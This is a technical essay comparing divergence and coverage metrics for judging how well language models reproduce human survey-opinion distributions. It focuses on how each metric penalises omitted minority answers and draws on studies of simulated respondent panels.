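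The abbreviation "JSD" is easy to misread because it can mean either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) use it for the distance in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, while Hu and colleagues use it for the divergence. A distance of 0.2 is a divergence of 0.04. Wu and Bodhwani sensibly ask authors to state which quantity they report and the base of the logarithm.

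The Hellinger distance is closely related to the JS divergence. *Deficit Estimates for the Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality* (2018) defines it as the square root of the sum of (√p − √q)², which has a maximum of √2. Other authors halve the sum first so that the maximum is 1. With the halving, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0255 for error A and 0.0015 for error B, and an omission adds e/2, as it does in the JS divergence. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well models match public opinion in Asia, uses the JS divergence and the Hellinger distance as its two primary metrics, but they are too similar for one to serve as a check on how the other treats missing answers.

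### Why very rare answers cost almost nothing

Suppose an evaluator wants a penalty of at least 0.01 for omitting any answer, however few people give it. The penalty is that large under TV only if the answer's share is at least 1%. The minimum share is about 2% for JS divergence and about 0.02% for JS distance. No continuous divergence can meet the requirement for every share.

Suppose nobody in a population gives a certain answer, and a model matches that population perfectly, so the divergence is zero. Then a share e of the people adopt the answer, but the model doesn't change and so omits it. The smaller e is, the less the human distribution has changed, and a continuous divergence changes only slightly when the distributions do. The divergence therefore approaches zero as e shrinks, and for a small enough e it falls below any minimum penalty the evaluator picks.

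"Barely changed" here means a small TV distance, but the argument doesn't depend on using TV. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows that distributions converge in JS distance exactly when they converge in TV. *Data Assimilation* (2015), a mathematics textbook, relates TV to the Hellinger distance in a similar way.

The argument doesn't apply to forward KL without a floor, because it isn't continuous. For an answer the model never gives, the penalty is zero if nobody gives it and infinite as soon as one person does. Adding a floor makes forward KL continuous, so the penalty approaches zero as the answer gets rarer, as it does with TV.

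A fixed minimum penalty therefore requires a discontinuous measure, such as a count of missing answers. With such a measure, one respondent's mistake can trigger the full penalty. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only answers given by more than a chosen share of respondents, but must then justify the threshold.

The argument applies only in the limit, and it shouldn't be used to justify a small penalty for omitting an answer that 5% of people give. The alpha divergence with α = 0.1 is continuous, and its penalty for an omission is ten times the missing share. The evaluator still has to choose how steeply the penalty falls as answers become rarer.

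### The reasons benchmark authors give

Avoiding infinite scores is the most common reason for choosing TV over KL. Meister and colleagues point out that zeros arise naturally in surveys, when no respondent picks an answer, and in models that write out percentages or a list of sampled answers. This is largely a statistical reason and a good one. Their sampling method had models write 30 answers in a row, and even a perfect sampler would miss a 5% answer in 21% of such lists. An infinite penalty for that would be absurd. (Answers that no respondent picks make only reverse KL infinite.)

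Finite penalties can still differ widely in size. Forward KL with a floor is finite, and so is the alpha divergence at α = 0.1. An evaluator who wants to avoid infinite penalties has a reason to reject raw forward KL, but must still decide whether the penalty for omitting a 5% answer should be 0.05 or ten times that.

Hu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues also value boundedness, which gives scores a fixed scale and stops one terrible question from swamping an average. This too is a statistical reason, though it limits the omission penalty more than it may seem to. Any two distributions with a TV of 0.05 consist of a common part, which makes up 95% of each, and a remaining 5% in which they share no answers. TV, JS and the alpha divergences are all convex, which means that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The common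 parts contribute zero, and the remaining 5% can contribute at most 5% of the maximum. So if a bounded metric is also convex, omitting a 5% answer from an otherwise accurate distribution can never use up more than 5% of the scale. TV charges the full 5% and JS about half of it. (The JS distance isn't convex, which is how it can charge 0.16.)

An evaluator who chooses a bounded, convex metric can still decide how heavily omissions count relative to small errors on common answers, since TV and JS weigh the two differently. However, any bounded metric limits the penalty for omissions.

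Results from Nie and colleagues show the practical effect of using a bounded metric. For each of 1,532 short stories, they asked 100 people which of two explanations better accounted for the ending, then compared the shares with the outputs of nine language models of the time. On JS distance, eight of the nine models beat a baseline that gave each explanation 50%, but none beat it on forward KL. BERT-base practically tied with the baseline on JS distance, at 0.321 each, but its KL was 3.80 nats against the baseline's 0.41. This is probably because the models were often nearly certain of one explanation when many people had chosen the other. Forward KL has no upper limit on the penalty for that error, and the baseline avoids it by giving both explanations equal weight.

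Both groups also mention symmetry, which is useful when neither distribution is the standard, for instance when comparing two countries. In an evaluation against human answers, the human distribution is the standard, and a symmetric metric penalizes a model equally for omitting an answer that 5% of people give and for assigning 5% to an invented one. A researcher who runs simulated surveys can delete an invented answer afterwards but can't recover an omitted one, so symmetry is a defect for that researcher. For a tool that briefs the public, inventing a view might well be worse than leaving out a rare one.

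Nie and colleagues prefer the JS distance partly because it is a metric in the mathematical sense. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. TV and the Hellinger distance also satisfy it, but the JS divergence doesn't. The JS divergence between "everyone says yes" and "everyone says no" is 1, although each is only 0.31 from an even split. The triangle inequality is useful for combining error bounds, but it has no bearing on how much a rare answer should count. For example, if a model is within 0.05 of a survey in TV, and the survey is within 0.03 of the population, the model is within 0.08 of the population.

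Hu and colleagues have a strong point that TV is easier to interpret than JS. TV equals the largest error a model makes on any single answer or combination of answers. If TV is 0.05, a council can use the model to estimate what share of residents want car-free streets expanded in some form, or any similar share, and be off by at most five percentage points. A JS value of 0.0257 bits has no such interpretation. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review by Gibbs and Su, likewise attributes TV's popularity to its natural interpretations and the bounding techniques it offers mathematicians.

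TV is easy to interpret, but relying on it still involves a judgement about what matters. Meister and colleagues illustrate their choice of metric with the same human shares as the car-free streets example, (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), and a model that gives (0.60, 0.40, 0). KL is infinite and TV is 0.05, which they take as a sign that the distributions are "very similar". Wu and Bodhwani discuss a model that gives (0.7, 0.3, 0) where people gave (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). TV is again small, at 0.1, but they call the missing answer "qualitatively different" from a frequency error of similar size. The two readings rest on different views of whether losing an answer matters more than getting its share wrong, and no statistical fact can settle that.

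Meister and colleagues mostly had large minorities in mind. They object to scoring models only on the most popular answer, and their example is a question on whether belief in God is important for being a good person, which split Americans 55% to 45%. A model that always gave the majority answer would have a TV of 0.45 on that question, which is clearly a poor score. TV is therefore adequate for detecting missing answers of that size.

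Hu and colleagues checked their TV results against JS and found a correlation of 0.92. This is reassuring about the overall ranking of the models, but it is weak evidence about omissions, because under either metric the penalty for omitting a view is at most that view's share.

Only one of the benchmarks explicitly mentions rare answers. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know facts about the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and sex. They used the sum of absolute differences, which is twice TV, to avoid KL's "sensitivity to low-probability events and support mismatch". Support mismatch means that one distribution gives zero probability to an answer the other includes, as when a model omits an answer entirely. The choice has a statistical rationale, because small shares are hard to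 estimate and KL magnifies the errors. But it also gives rare outcomes little weight, which fits poorly with the benchmark's own example of a user who asks about her risk of a disease. A model that put everyone's risk of a one-in-a-hundred disease at zero would be off by only 0.02 on this measure.

Plečko and colleagues use a baseline that partly reverses that decision. They convert each distance to a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means no better than an uninformed baseline. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on several traits, one of the baselines always predicts the more common outcome. If 5% of people have a condition and a model predicts that nobody does, the model matches this baseline and scores 0. Hu and colleagues use only an even split as their baseline, and its average TV from the human answers is about 0.34. The same model would score about 85 against that baseline. Both benchmarks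 measure the same distance, up to a factor of two, so the scores differ only because the zero points differ. Readers need to know how a published TV score was rescaled before they can interpret it as a penalty for omission.

The last reason is convenience. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the JS distance as its primary metric because it treats answers as unordered categories and so applies to every question in a mixed survey. The drawback is that it ignores order on questions whose answers have one. Santurkar and colleagues rejected both KL and TV because they ignore that order and can give misleading estimates of disagreement. Moving the 5% who want to keep current access to "expand with exemptions" is surely a milder error than moving them to "expand broadly". Yet TV is 0.05 in both cases, and JS is slightly higher for the milder error, at 0.0262 bits against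 0.0257.

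## Wasserstein distance on ordered answers

The Wasserstein distance, which some papers call the earth mover's distance, depends on the order of the answers, unlike TV and JS. An evaluator places the answers on a line, usually at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and moves probability between them until the model's distribution matches the human one. Each move adds the probability moved times the number of steps it travels, and the distance is the smallest possible total.

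In the car-free streets example, the scale runs from "expand broadly" through "expand with exemptions" to "keep current access". Error A moves 5% of residents two steps, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.10. Error B moves 5% one step, which gives a distance of 0.05.

On a single line, a formula gives the cheapest cost directly. Let F(k) be the cumulative share, meaning the share of people who give answer k or any answer before it. With N answers,

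W = sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|

The formula works because anyone who moves from the first answer to the third crosses two boundaries, and the gap between the cumulative shares at a boundary is the net share that must cross it.

| | Share up to "expand broadly" | Share up to "expand with exemptions" | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Error A | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
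| Error B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 |

Santurkar and colleagues used this distance to build OpinionQA's alignment score. They divide it by N − 1, the greatest distance possible on the scale, subtract the result from 1 and average over the questions. A perfect match scores 1, error A scores 0.95 and error B scores 0.975. All Wasserstein values in the worked examples below are also divided by N − 1, so they run from 0 to 1.

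*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) later applied the score to 144 questions from the World Values Survey in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States.

### Share times distance

If a model omits an answer with share e and moves that share d steps along a scale of N answers, the omission penalty is e × d/(N − 1). For a given share, the penalty therefore depends on how far the share moves and how many answers the question offers. The next table gives the penalty for omitting an answer with a 5% share at one end of the scale.

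| Answers on the scale | Share moves to the neighbouring answer | Share moves to the far end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.050 |

TV would be 0.05 in every cell. The normalised Wasserstein distance cannot exceed TV, because probability mass cannot move farther than the length of the scale. A penalty of 0.0125 is also small next to the differences in published comparisons. For example, the gap between DeepSeek-R1's scores for Egypt and the United States is about nine times as large.

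Wasserstein distance adds no penalty for leaving an answer empty. Error A is worse than error B because it moves residents farther. If the model had moved the same 5% only as far as "expand with exemptions", error A's distance would have been 0.025, the same as error B's, even though the model would still have omitted "keep current access".

### Strong and mild versions of a view

On most opinion scales, the answer next to an extreme one is a milder version of the same view, such as "oppose" next to "strongly oppose". A model that reports strong opponents as mild ones therefore gets the smallest penalty the scale allows.

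Suppose people answer a question on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour", and their shares are (0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10). One model never gives either strong answer and moves the share of each to the answer next to it. Another keeps all five answers but moves 5% of all respondents from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour".

| | Model's shares | Wasserstein | TV | JS (bits) |
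|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong views | (0, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35, 0) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.112 |
| 5% switched sides | (0.05, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The Wasserstein distance is the same for both errors, although the first model omits the answers of a fifth of the population. Equal scores are reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how the public leans, since the first model gets the average position exactly right and the second is off by 0.2 points. The metric is a poor fit if the evaluator wants to know how many people feel strongly enough to campaign or change their vote over the issue.

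Reporting the spread of answers next to the distance would show the difference. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) does this using the variance of the answers divided by the square of the scale's length. In the example, the variance is 0.081 for the humans, 0.044 for the model with no strong views, and 0.079 for the model that switched 5% of people.

Their results suggest the extra number is worth having. They asked a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. For nine of the ten groups, adding a persona to the prompt brought the model's distribution closer to the human one. But it also made the model's answers less varied for every group, and they were already less varied than people's answers without the persona. An evaluator who looked only at the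 distance would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of variety.

### A split population

Suppose half the population is at each end of a five-point scale, so p = (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). The next table compares four models of this population.

| | Model's shares | Wasserstein | TV | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the middle | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One camp erased | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
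| Both camps made mild | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even spread | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The model that puts everyone in the middle moves everyone two steps, and the model that erases one camp moves half the people four steps. Both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, as does any other model that puts everyone on a single answer.

These two errors differ in practice. The first model gives every simulated respondent the same answer, one that no one in the population holds. The second describes half the population correctly and leaves out the other half. TV measures the share of people with the wrong answer, so it ranks the second model higher, which is the better ranking for simulating respondents. For estimating the average position, the first model is better because its average is exactly right, while the second model's is off by half the scale.

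On ordered answers, TV gives the worst possible score to a model that predicts both camps but makes their views too mild, and a better score to one that leaves out one camp completely. The Wasserstein distance reverses that ranking, which seems right for most purposes.

The Wasserstein distance also ranks the even spread ahead of the erased camp, whereas TV and JS reverse that order. Its penalty for an omission is small when the omitted answer has a close neighbour that takes its share. When the omitted camp is far from everyone else, the penalty is as large as TV's, while smaller shifts elsewhere on the scale count for less than under TV.

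Suppose 90% of people are at one end of the scale and 10% at the other. A model that erases the 10% has a Wasserstein distance of 0.10. A model that keeps them but moves 40% of the population from the strong majority answer to the milder answer next to it also scores 0.10. Under TV, the second error scores four times as high as the first. An evaluator who mainly worries about isolated minorities may therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance to TV.

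### Answers without an order

The Wasserstein distance needs a distance between each pair of answers, but many survey questions don't have one. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets form a clear scale, although the dataset assigns numbers to all of them.

One OpinionQA question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position. The answers are having children early (1), waiting until she has an established career (2), and not having children at all (3). If 5% of people choose "not having children at all" and a model omits that answer, moving its share to "having children early", the penalty is 0.05. If the survey had listed "not having children at all" second, the penalty would be 0.025, even though the error would be just as serious.

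The natural solution is to make every answer equally far from every other. If every move covers a distance of 1, the smallest total distance is the share of people who have to move, which is TV. As Williams and colleagues point out, TV is therefore a special case of the Wasserstein distance. An evaluator who uses TV on an ordered scale assumes that "strongly oppose" is as far from "oppose" as it is from "strongly favour".

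Neutral answers cause a smaller problem. Santurkar and colleagues put an answer such as "neither good nor bad" at the average of the other positions, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither" become 1, 2 and 1.5. Omitting the neutral answer then adds half its share to the Wasserstein distance, whichever side absorbs it. The evaluator also has to divide the Wasserstein distance by the gap between the highest and lowest positions, as Merzlyakova and colleagues do. That gap is 1 here, and dividing by N − 1, which is 2, would give a completely wrong model an alignment score of 0.5.

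Leaving answers off the scale can also hide a model's failure to give them. Wu and colleagues remove "refused" and "don't know" before they calculate the Wasserstein distance, so a model that never answers "don't know" incurs no penalty, even if many people gave that answer. An evaluator can recover this information by reporting the rates of these answers separately, as OpinionQA does for refusals. Santurkar and colleagues found that refusals made up about 1.5% of human answers, but one early model, j1-grande, assigned them 21% of its probability.

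### Switching and blending metrics

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the Wasserstein distance only where the answers have an order. Williams and colleagues use it for ordered questions and TV for the 18 of their 193 questions whose answers have no order. Wu and colleagues report a secondary "Hybrid" score that uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and the JS distance for the rest. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studies reward models, which score responses during preference training. It chooses the metric by dataset, using the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and the JS distance for PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Elle's version of the alignment score accepts any distance, as long as the evaluator divides it by its maximum.

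Merzlyakova and colleagues instead calculate both distances for every question and average them, so that neither assumption about order fully determines the result.

The penalty for omitting an answer varies widely with these choices. The next table shows approximate penalties for omitting a 5% answer from an otherwise accurate distribution, with a five-point scale for the ordered questions.

| | Ordered, share moves to neighbour | Ordered, share moves to far end | Unordered |
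|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wu and colleagues (Hybrid) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Elle | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Merzlyakova and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.10, depending on the listed order |

(Wu and colleagues use natural logarithms, which is why their JS penalty is lower than Elle's.)

Switching to TV seems the best of these options for a single average. TV and the Wasserstein distance both measure how much people would have to be moved between answers to make two distributions match, so a value of 0.05 means much the same on either kind of question. With the JS distance, the same omission can count ten times as much on an unordered question as on an ordered one. Wu and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the sizes of the two metrics, but an average over both kinds of question adds them together anyway. A safer approach is to report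 ordered and unordered questions separately.

Equal weights don't give the two metrics equal influence in a blend either. In the open-ended tests by Merzlyakova and colleagues, the JS distance supplied about two-thirds of the combined score because its values tend to be larger. In the car-free streets example, the blend gives 0.105 for error A and 0.035 for error B, a ratio of three to one, compared with two to one under the Wasserstein distance alone.

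Every switching rule also needs a way to decide which questions are ordered. Wu and colleagues search the answers for words such as "strongly", "somewhat" and "often", and classify 59% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, a multi-country survey dataset, as ordered. The car-free streets answers have an obvious order but contain none of these words, so such a rule would probably treat them as unordered. Error A would then score 0.13 instead of 0.05.

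### Near misses and distinct positions

The main argument for the Wasserstein distance is that predicting a nearby answer on a scale is a smaller error than predicting a distant one. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everyone answers "a great deal". One model always gives "a fair amount", the next answer on the scale, and another always gives "not at all", the last. For both models, TV is 1 and forward KL is infinite. On a four-point scale, the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. Differences between neighboring answers may also be partly survey noise, since a person who ticks "a fair amount" today might well tick "a great deal" next month.

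The error in a model's average rating can't be larger than the Wasserstein distance before normalisation. If a model has an alignment score of 0.95 on a five-point question, its average is off by at most 0.2 points.

Wasserstein distance does detect large-scale omission. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with the answer distributions of different US groups, to train models to predict public opinion. On OpinionQA, an even split over the answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the distribution of human answers. Llama-2-7B-chat, which tended to put most of its probability on a single answer, had an average distance of 0.308 before training on SubPOP and 0.109 after.

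The first objection to using Wasserstein distance this way is that it treats the answers as equally spaced. One OpinionQA question asks what the law on abortion will be in 2050, with the answers "legal with no restrictions", "legal but with some restrictions", "illegal except in certain cases" and "illegal with no exceptions". Moving from the second answer to the third changes whether abortion is generally legal, but it counts as the same distance as any other single step.

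An evaluator can change the spacing. If the four answers sit at 0, 1, 3 and 4, crossing from legal to illegal counts twice as much as either of the other steps. The cumulative formula still works if each gap is multiplied by the width of its step. This makes the evaluator's judgement explicit, but the evaluator has to make and defend it for every question. No spacing can raise the normalised penalty for an omission above the omitted answer's share, so an evaluator who wants a higher penalty needs another metric.

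The more serious objection is that the distance can give only a small penalty for losing a distinct position when that position is next to a popular one. If the 5% who want to keep current access are moved to the neighbouring answer, all opposition to expansion disappears from the results, but the penalty is only 0.025.

An experiment with SubPOP's training method gives some evidence that this blind spot matters. Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 90% of the OpinionQA questions they used, once to minimise forward KL and once to minimise the Wasserstein distance, and tested both versions on the rest. The two versions reached similar Wasserstein distances, but the one trained to minimise Wasserstein distance had a higher forward KL. They attribute this to KL's penalty for very low probabilities, which can change a lot without much affecting the distribution's overall shape. They used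 forward KL for most of their training, partly because it doesn't need ordered answers, and the Wasserstein distance for evaluation. That combination is sensible, but an evaluator who saw only the Wasserstein scores would have had little reason to prefer either version.

(There is also a statistical flaw: when the human shares come from a limited sample, a wrong distribution can have a lower Wasserstein distance on average than the true one, which squaring the cumulative gaps prevents.)

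For ordered questions, the Wasserstein distance works well for estimating where a public stands. To find out whether a model has lost a position, the evaluator should also list the answers to which the model gave no probability, since the distance can be low even when several are missing.

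## Scores that look for missing answers

Every divergence covered so far combines omissions with other errors in a single number. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has left out an answer can check directly, using any of four scores:

- The zero-coverage count is the number of answers that people give and the model never gives.
- The unexpressed human share is the share of people who give those answers.
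- Recall above a stated share takes the answers that at least, say, 1% of people give, and reports how many of them the model gives at all.
- The largest log ratio is the highest value of log(p/q) over all the answers.

| | TV | Zero-coverage count | Unexpressed human share | Recall above 1% | Largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error A | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 2 of 3 | infinite |
| Error B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.15 |

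All four scores differ between the two errors, which have the same TV, but recall differs only if its threshold is low enough. If the evaluator counts only answers that at least 10% of people give, error A has a recall of 2 of 2.

The largest log ratio shows how far the model underestimates its most underestimated answer. Under error B, that answer is "expand with exemptions", which is 1.17 times as common among residents as in the model's output. If a model gave "keep current access" a probability of 0.1% when 5% of residents support it, the ratio would be 50 and its logarithm 3.9. A researcher would then need about 50,000 simulated residents to find as many supporters of current access as there are among 1,000 real ones.

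This score ignores how many people hold the neglected view. An answer with a human share of 0.1% and a model share of 0.002% also has a ratio of 50, so it makes sense to apply the score only above a minimum human share. (Worst-group reporting in fairness research similarly looks at the worst case, while tail-weighted scoring rules in forecasting keep an average and give rare outcomes more weight in it.)

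Two of these scores, the largest log ratio and the unexpressed human share, bound KL divergence. Rényi divergences have a setting called the order, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012) explain in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never falls as the order rises. At order 1, it is KL divergence. From humans to model, the divergence at infinite order is the largest log ratio, so forward KL can never exceed that ratio. From model to humans, the divergence at order 0 is −log(1 − u), where u is the unexpressed human share, so reverse KL can never be lower than that.

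A published reverse KL therefore caps the unexpressed share at 1 − exp(−reverse KL). The cap is 5.1% for error A, which actually omits 5%, and 0.6% for error B. TV is also a cap, because an omitted answer adds its whole share to the total shortfall, but it is 0.05 for both errors and so can't rule out a 5% omission in either. A low reverse KL or TV can rule out a large omission, but it can't show that nothing was omitted.

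When researchers sample a model's answers, some will be missing by chance. If a model matched the car-free streets shares exactly, ten draws would miss the answers of 3.5% of residents on average, and 100 draws would miss those of 0.03%. Statisticians call the share of a population that a sample fails to cover the missing mass. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) analyses the usual estimate, which is the number of answers that appear exactly once divided by the sample size. For a model's own output, this estimates the chance that the next draw will produce a new answer. If that chance is close to zero, further sampling probably won't fill many gaps.

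### Empty answers in simulated panels

Doudkin, who defined the zero-coverage count and the unexpressed human share, applied them to panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. Each respondent was a persona made up of four attributes, such as age band and education. The respondents answered six "select all that apply" questions from surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They answered each question twice, in separate calls, once by listing the answers that applied and once by giving every answer a probability.

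The main results use only three of the six questions, because for the other three the simulated panel didn't represent the same population as the survey. One survey, for example, covered only internet users. Three to five models answered each main question, and each pairing of a model with a possible answer is one of the 128 slots mentioned earlier. The listing method left 66 of these slots empty, and the probability method left none.

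Some of the missing answers were common. In the US survey, 22.1% of people had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no respondent who had. In the German survey, 23% named immigration as an important issue, but two of the three models produced nobody who did. No model's panel included anyone who had married, had a child or been a victim of crime, though each applied to between 2% and 4% of people.

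People could select several answers, so the unexpressed human share here is a sum of percentages and can exceed 100. It reached 108 points for one German panel. People's selections on that question totaled 192 points, so more than half of them were answers the panel never gave.

Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels. The study tested only other companies' models, and its results are evidence against the usual way of validating such products.

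The study's caveats matter more for rare answers than for common ones. With only four attributes, the 500 personas produce between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and repeated calls with the same prompt gave nearly the same answers. Doudkin calculated how often an accurate panel would miss each answer if it had one independent respondent per distinct prompt. Of the 85 empty pairings across all six questions, 18 had at least a 5% chance of occurring in such a panel, all for answers that no more than 4% of people gave. Another 34 had a chance below one in a thousand, all for answers that at least 8% gave. Chance could therefore partly explain the missing newlyweds, but almost certainly not the missing emergency-room visits.

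The contrast with probabilities is also less clear-cut than 66 against 0 suggests. An answer counts as covered if a persona gives it any probability above zero, even though the persona might never choose it. Probabilities don't always prevent omissions, either. In a further test on narrower groups, GPT-4o mini gave a probability of exactly zero to 8 of 13 life events when it simulated women over 65 in the US South with a four-year degree.

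The prompt told personas to answer according to what was "typical and plausible". When Doudkin removed that instruction for one model, the number of empty answers stayed at eight of 13, so the instruction doesn't seem to explain that model's missing answers.

### Why average error missed the gaps

Researchers commonly validate simulated panels by their average error, the mean gap in percentage points between the panel's share and the human share for each answer. When each person gives one answer, the average error equals TV times 2/N, where N is the number of answers. The next table gives Doudkin's results for the 13 life events when personas listed their answers. The last column shows the part of the average error that comes from empty answers, which is the unexpressed share divided by 13.

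| Model | Empty answers | Unexpressed human share (summed points) | Average error | Part due to empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 47.3 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 66.7 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 44.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 | 44.6 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

The two models with the lowest average error left out the most answers. GPT-4o mini left out the fewest and had the second-highest error. An answer that a model never gives can add no more to the total error than the share of people who chose it, and most of these shares were small. Claude Haiku 4.5 never gave nine of the 13 answers, but more than half of its error came from the other four.

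Average error can even favour leaving an answer out. Across all six questions, Doudkin found that the average error for the rarest third of answers was about four points lower when personas listed answers than when they gave probabilities. In one group of American men, 1.9% had recently married. The share in GPT-4o mini's panel was zero when its personas listed answers and 22.2% when they gave probabilities, errors of 1.9 and 20.3 points. Zero is clearly the better estimate, but only the second panel includes any recently married men for a researcher to question.

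### Pairing a coverage score with a divergence

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall discrepancy together with a check for missing answers. In their example, the human distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). The model omits the third answer, so the unexpressed human share is 10%. The total variation distance (TV) is also 10%, so the omission accounts for the entire discrepancy.

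That comparison works for any question with one answer per person. The unexpressed share can't exceed TV, so dividing it by TV gives the fraction of the discrepancy that omission accounts for. The fraction is 1 for error A and 0 for error B. An evaluator who already reports TV can calculate this fraction from the same data.

Coverage scores should be paired with another score because they are easy to pass. In the next table, one model splits its probability evenly over the three car-free streets answers. Another makes error A but moves 0.1% of the probability from "expand with exemptions" to "keep current access".

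| | TV | Zero-coverage count | Unexpressed human share | Largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error A | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | infinite |
| Error A with a token 0.1% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Even split | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |

The token 0.1% gives the model a perfect result on every test for zeros without increasing its TV. A developer could get the same result on any question by mixing a tiny amount of the even split into the model's output. The natural fix is to treat an answer as missing when the model's share falls below some fraction of the human share, such as a tenth. A threshold of one tenth returns the token model's unexpressed share to 5% and is equivalent to capping the log ratio at log 10, or 2.3.

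The even split also passes that test. It understates only answers with an above-average share, so no coverage score aimed at minority answers penalizes it, even though it gives "keep current access" nearly seven times its true share. Wu and Bodhwani suggest balancing coverage with validity, the fraction of the model's answers that people support. Validity penalizes a model that invents views, but residents support all three answers here, so the even split is perfectly valid. The overstatement shows up only in a score that compares the model's share for each answer with the residents' share.

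Doudkin's German question is a real case of full coverage with poor accuracy. When personas gave probabilities, every issue received some weight, but the average error rose from 16 to 27 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 15 to 35 for GPT-4o mini. People could choose at most two issues, but the personas' probabilities added up to more than six. Scaling them down to a total of at most two cut the errors to 3 and 5 points.

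At least one recent evaluation already reports both coverage and divergence. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) sorted the topics of human book reviews into clusters, then measured the share of clusters that appeared at least once in a model's reviews and the JS divergence between the human and model distributions. GPT-4 covered 63% of the clusters at best. In the main comparison, giving models personas improved both scores more than relying on random variation in sampling did. Coverage measured this way rises as a model writes more reviews, so the number of reviews has to be fixed. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) notes that the comparison used human samples of equal size.

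Two scores don't give a single ranking of models when they disagree. For simulation, one reasonable rule is to require a minimum coverage and then rank the models that pass by TV. Error A would fail, error B would come first and the even split would come last. An evaluator estimating public opinion could rank by TV alone and publish the missing answers next to the TV score.

### Missing respondents

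A model can also give every answer in the right proportion and still leave people out. For example, residents might form four equal groups on two yes-or-no questions: yes to both, no to both, yes to only the first and yes to only the second. If half of the simulated residents say yes to both and the rest say no to both, each question still splits evenly, so TV on each question is zero and no answer is missing. But half of the real residents hold a combination of views that no simulated resident holds.

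With 100 questions, hardly any two people give identical answers throughout, so an evaluator can't just count missing combinations. Kumagae and Kaneko instead measure how far each person's answers are from those of the most similar simulated respondent, and take the distance within which 95% of people have such a match. The respondent coverage gap is this distance divided by the same 95% distance between each person and the nearest other person. It is about 1 if the simulated respondents cover the population as well as a second sample of people would, and higher if some people have no close counterpart.

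| | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models with corrected answer shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

In these main tests, all six language models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and so ignores connections between a person's views. The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people used for scoring. Some changes, such as showing a model all of its earlier answers, brought individual models level with the separate draws or slightly ahead, but no language model matched the statistical model of pairs.

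Scores for single questions barely reflected these differences. Among the methods with matching answer shares, the average JS distance on the World Values Survey was between 0.08 and 0.11, while the coverage gap ranged from 1.04 to 1.16.

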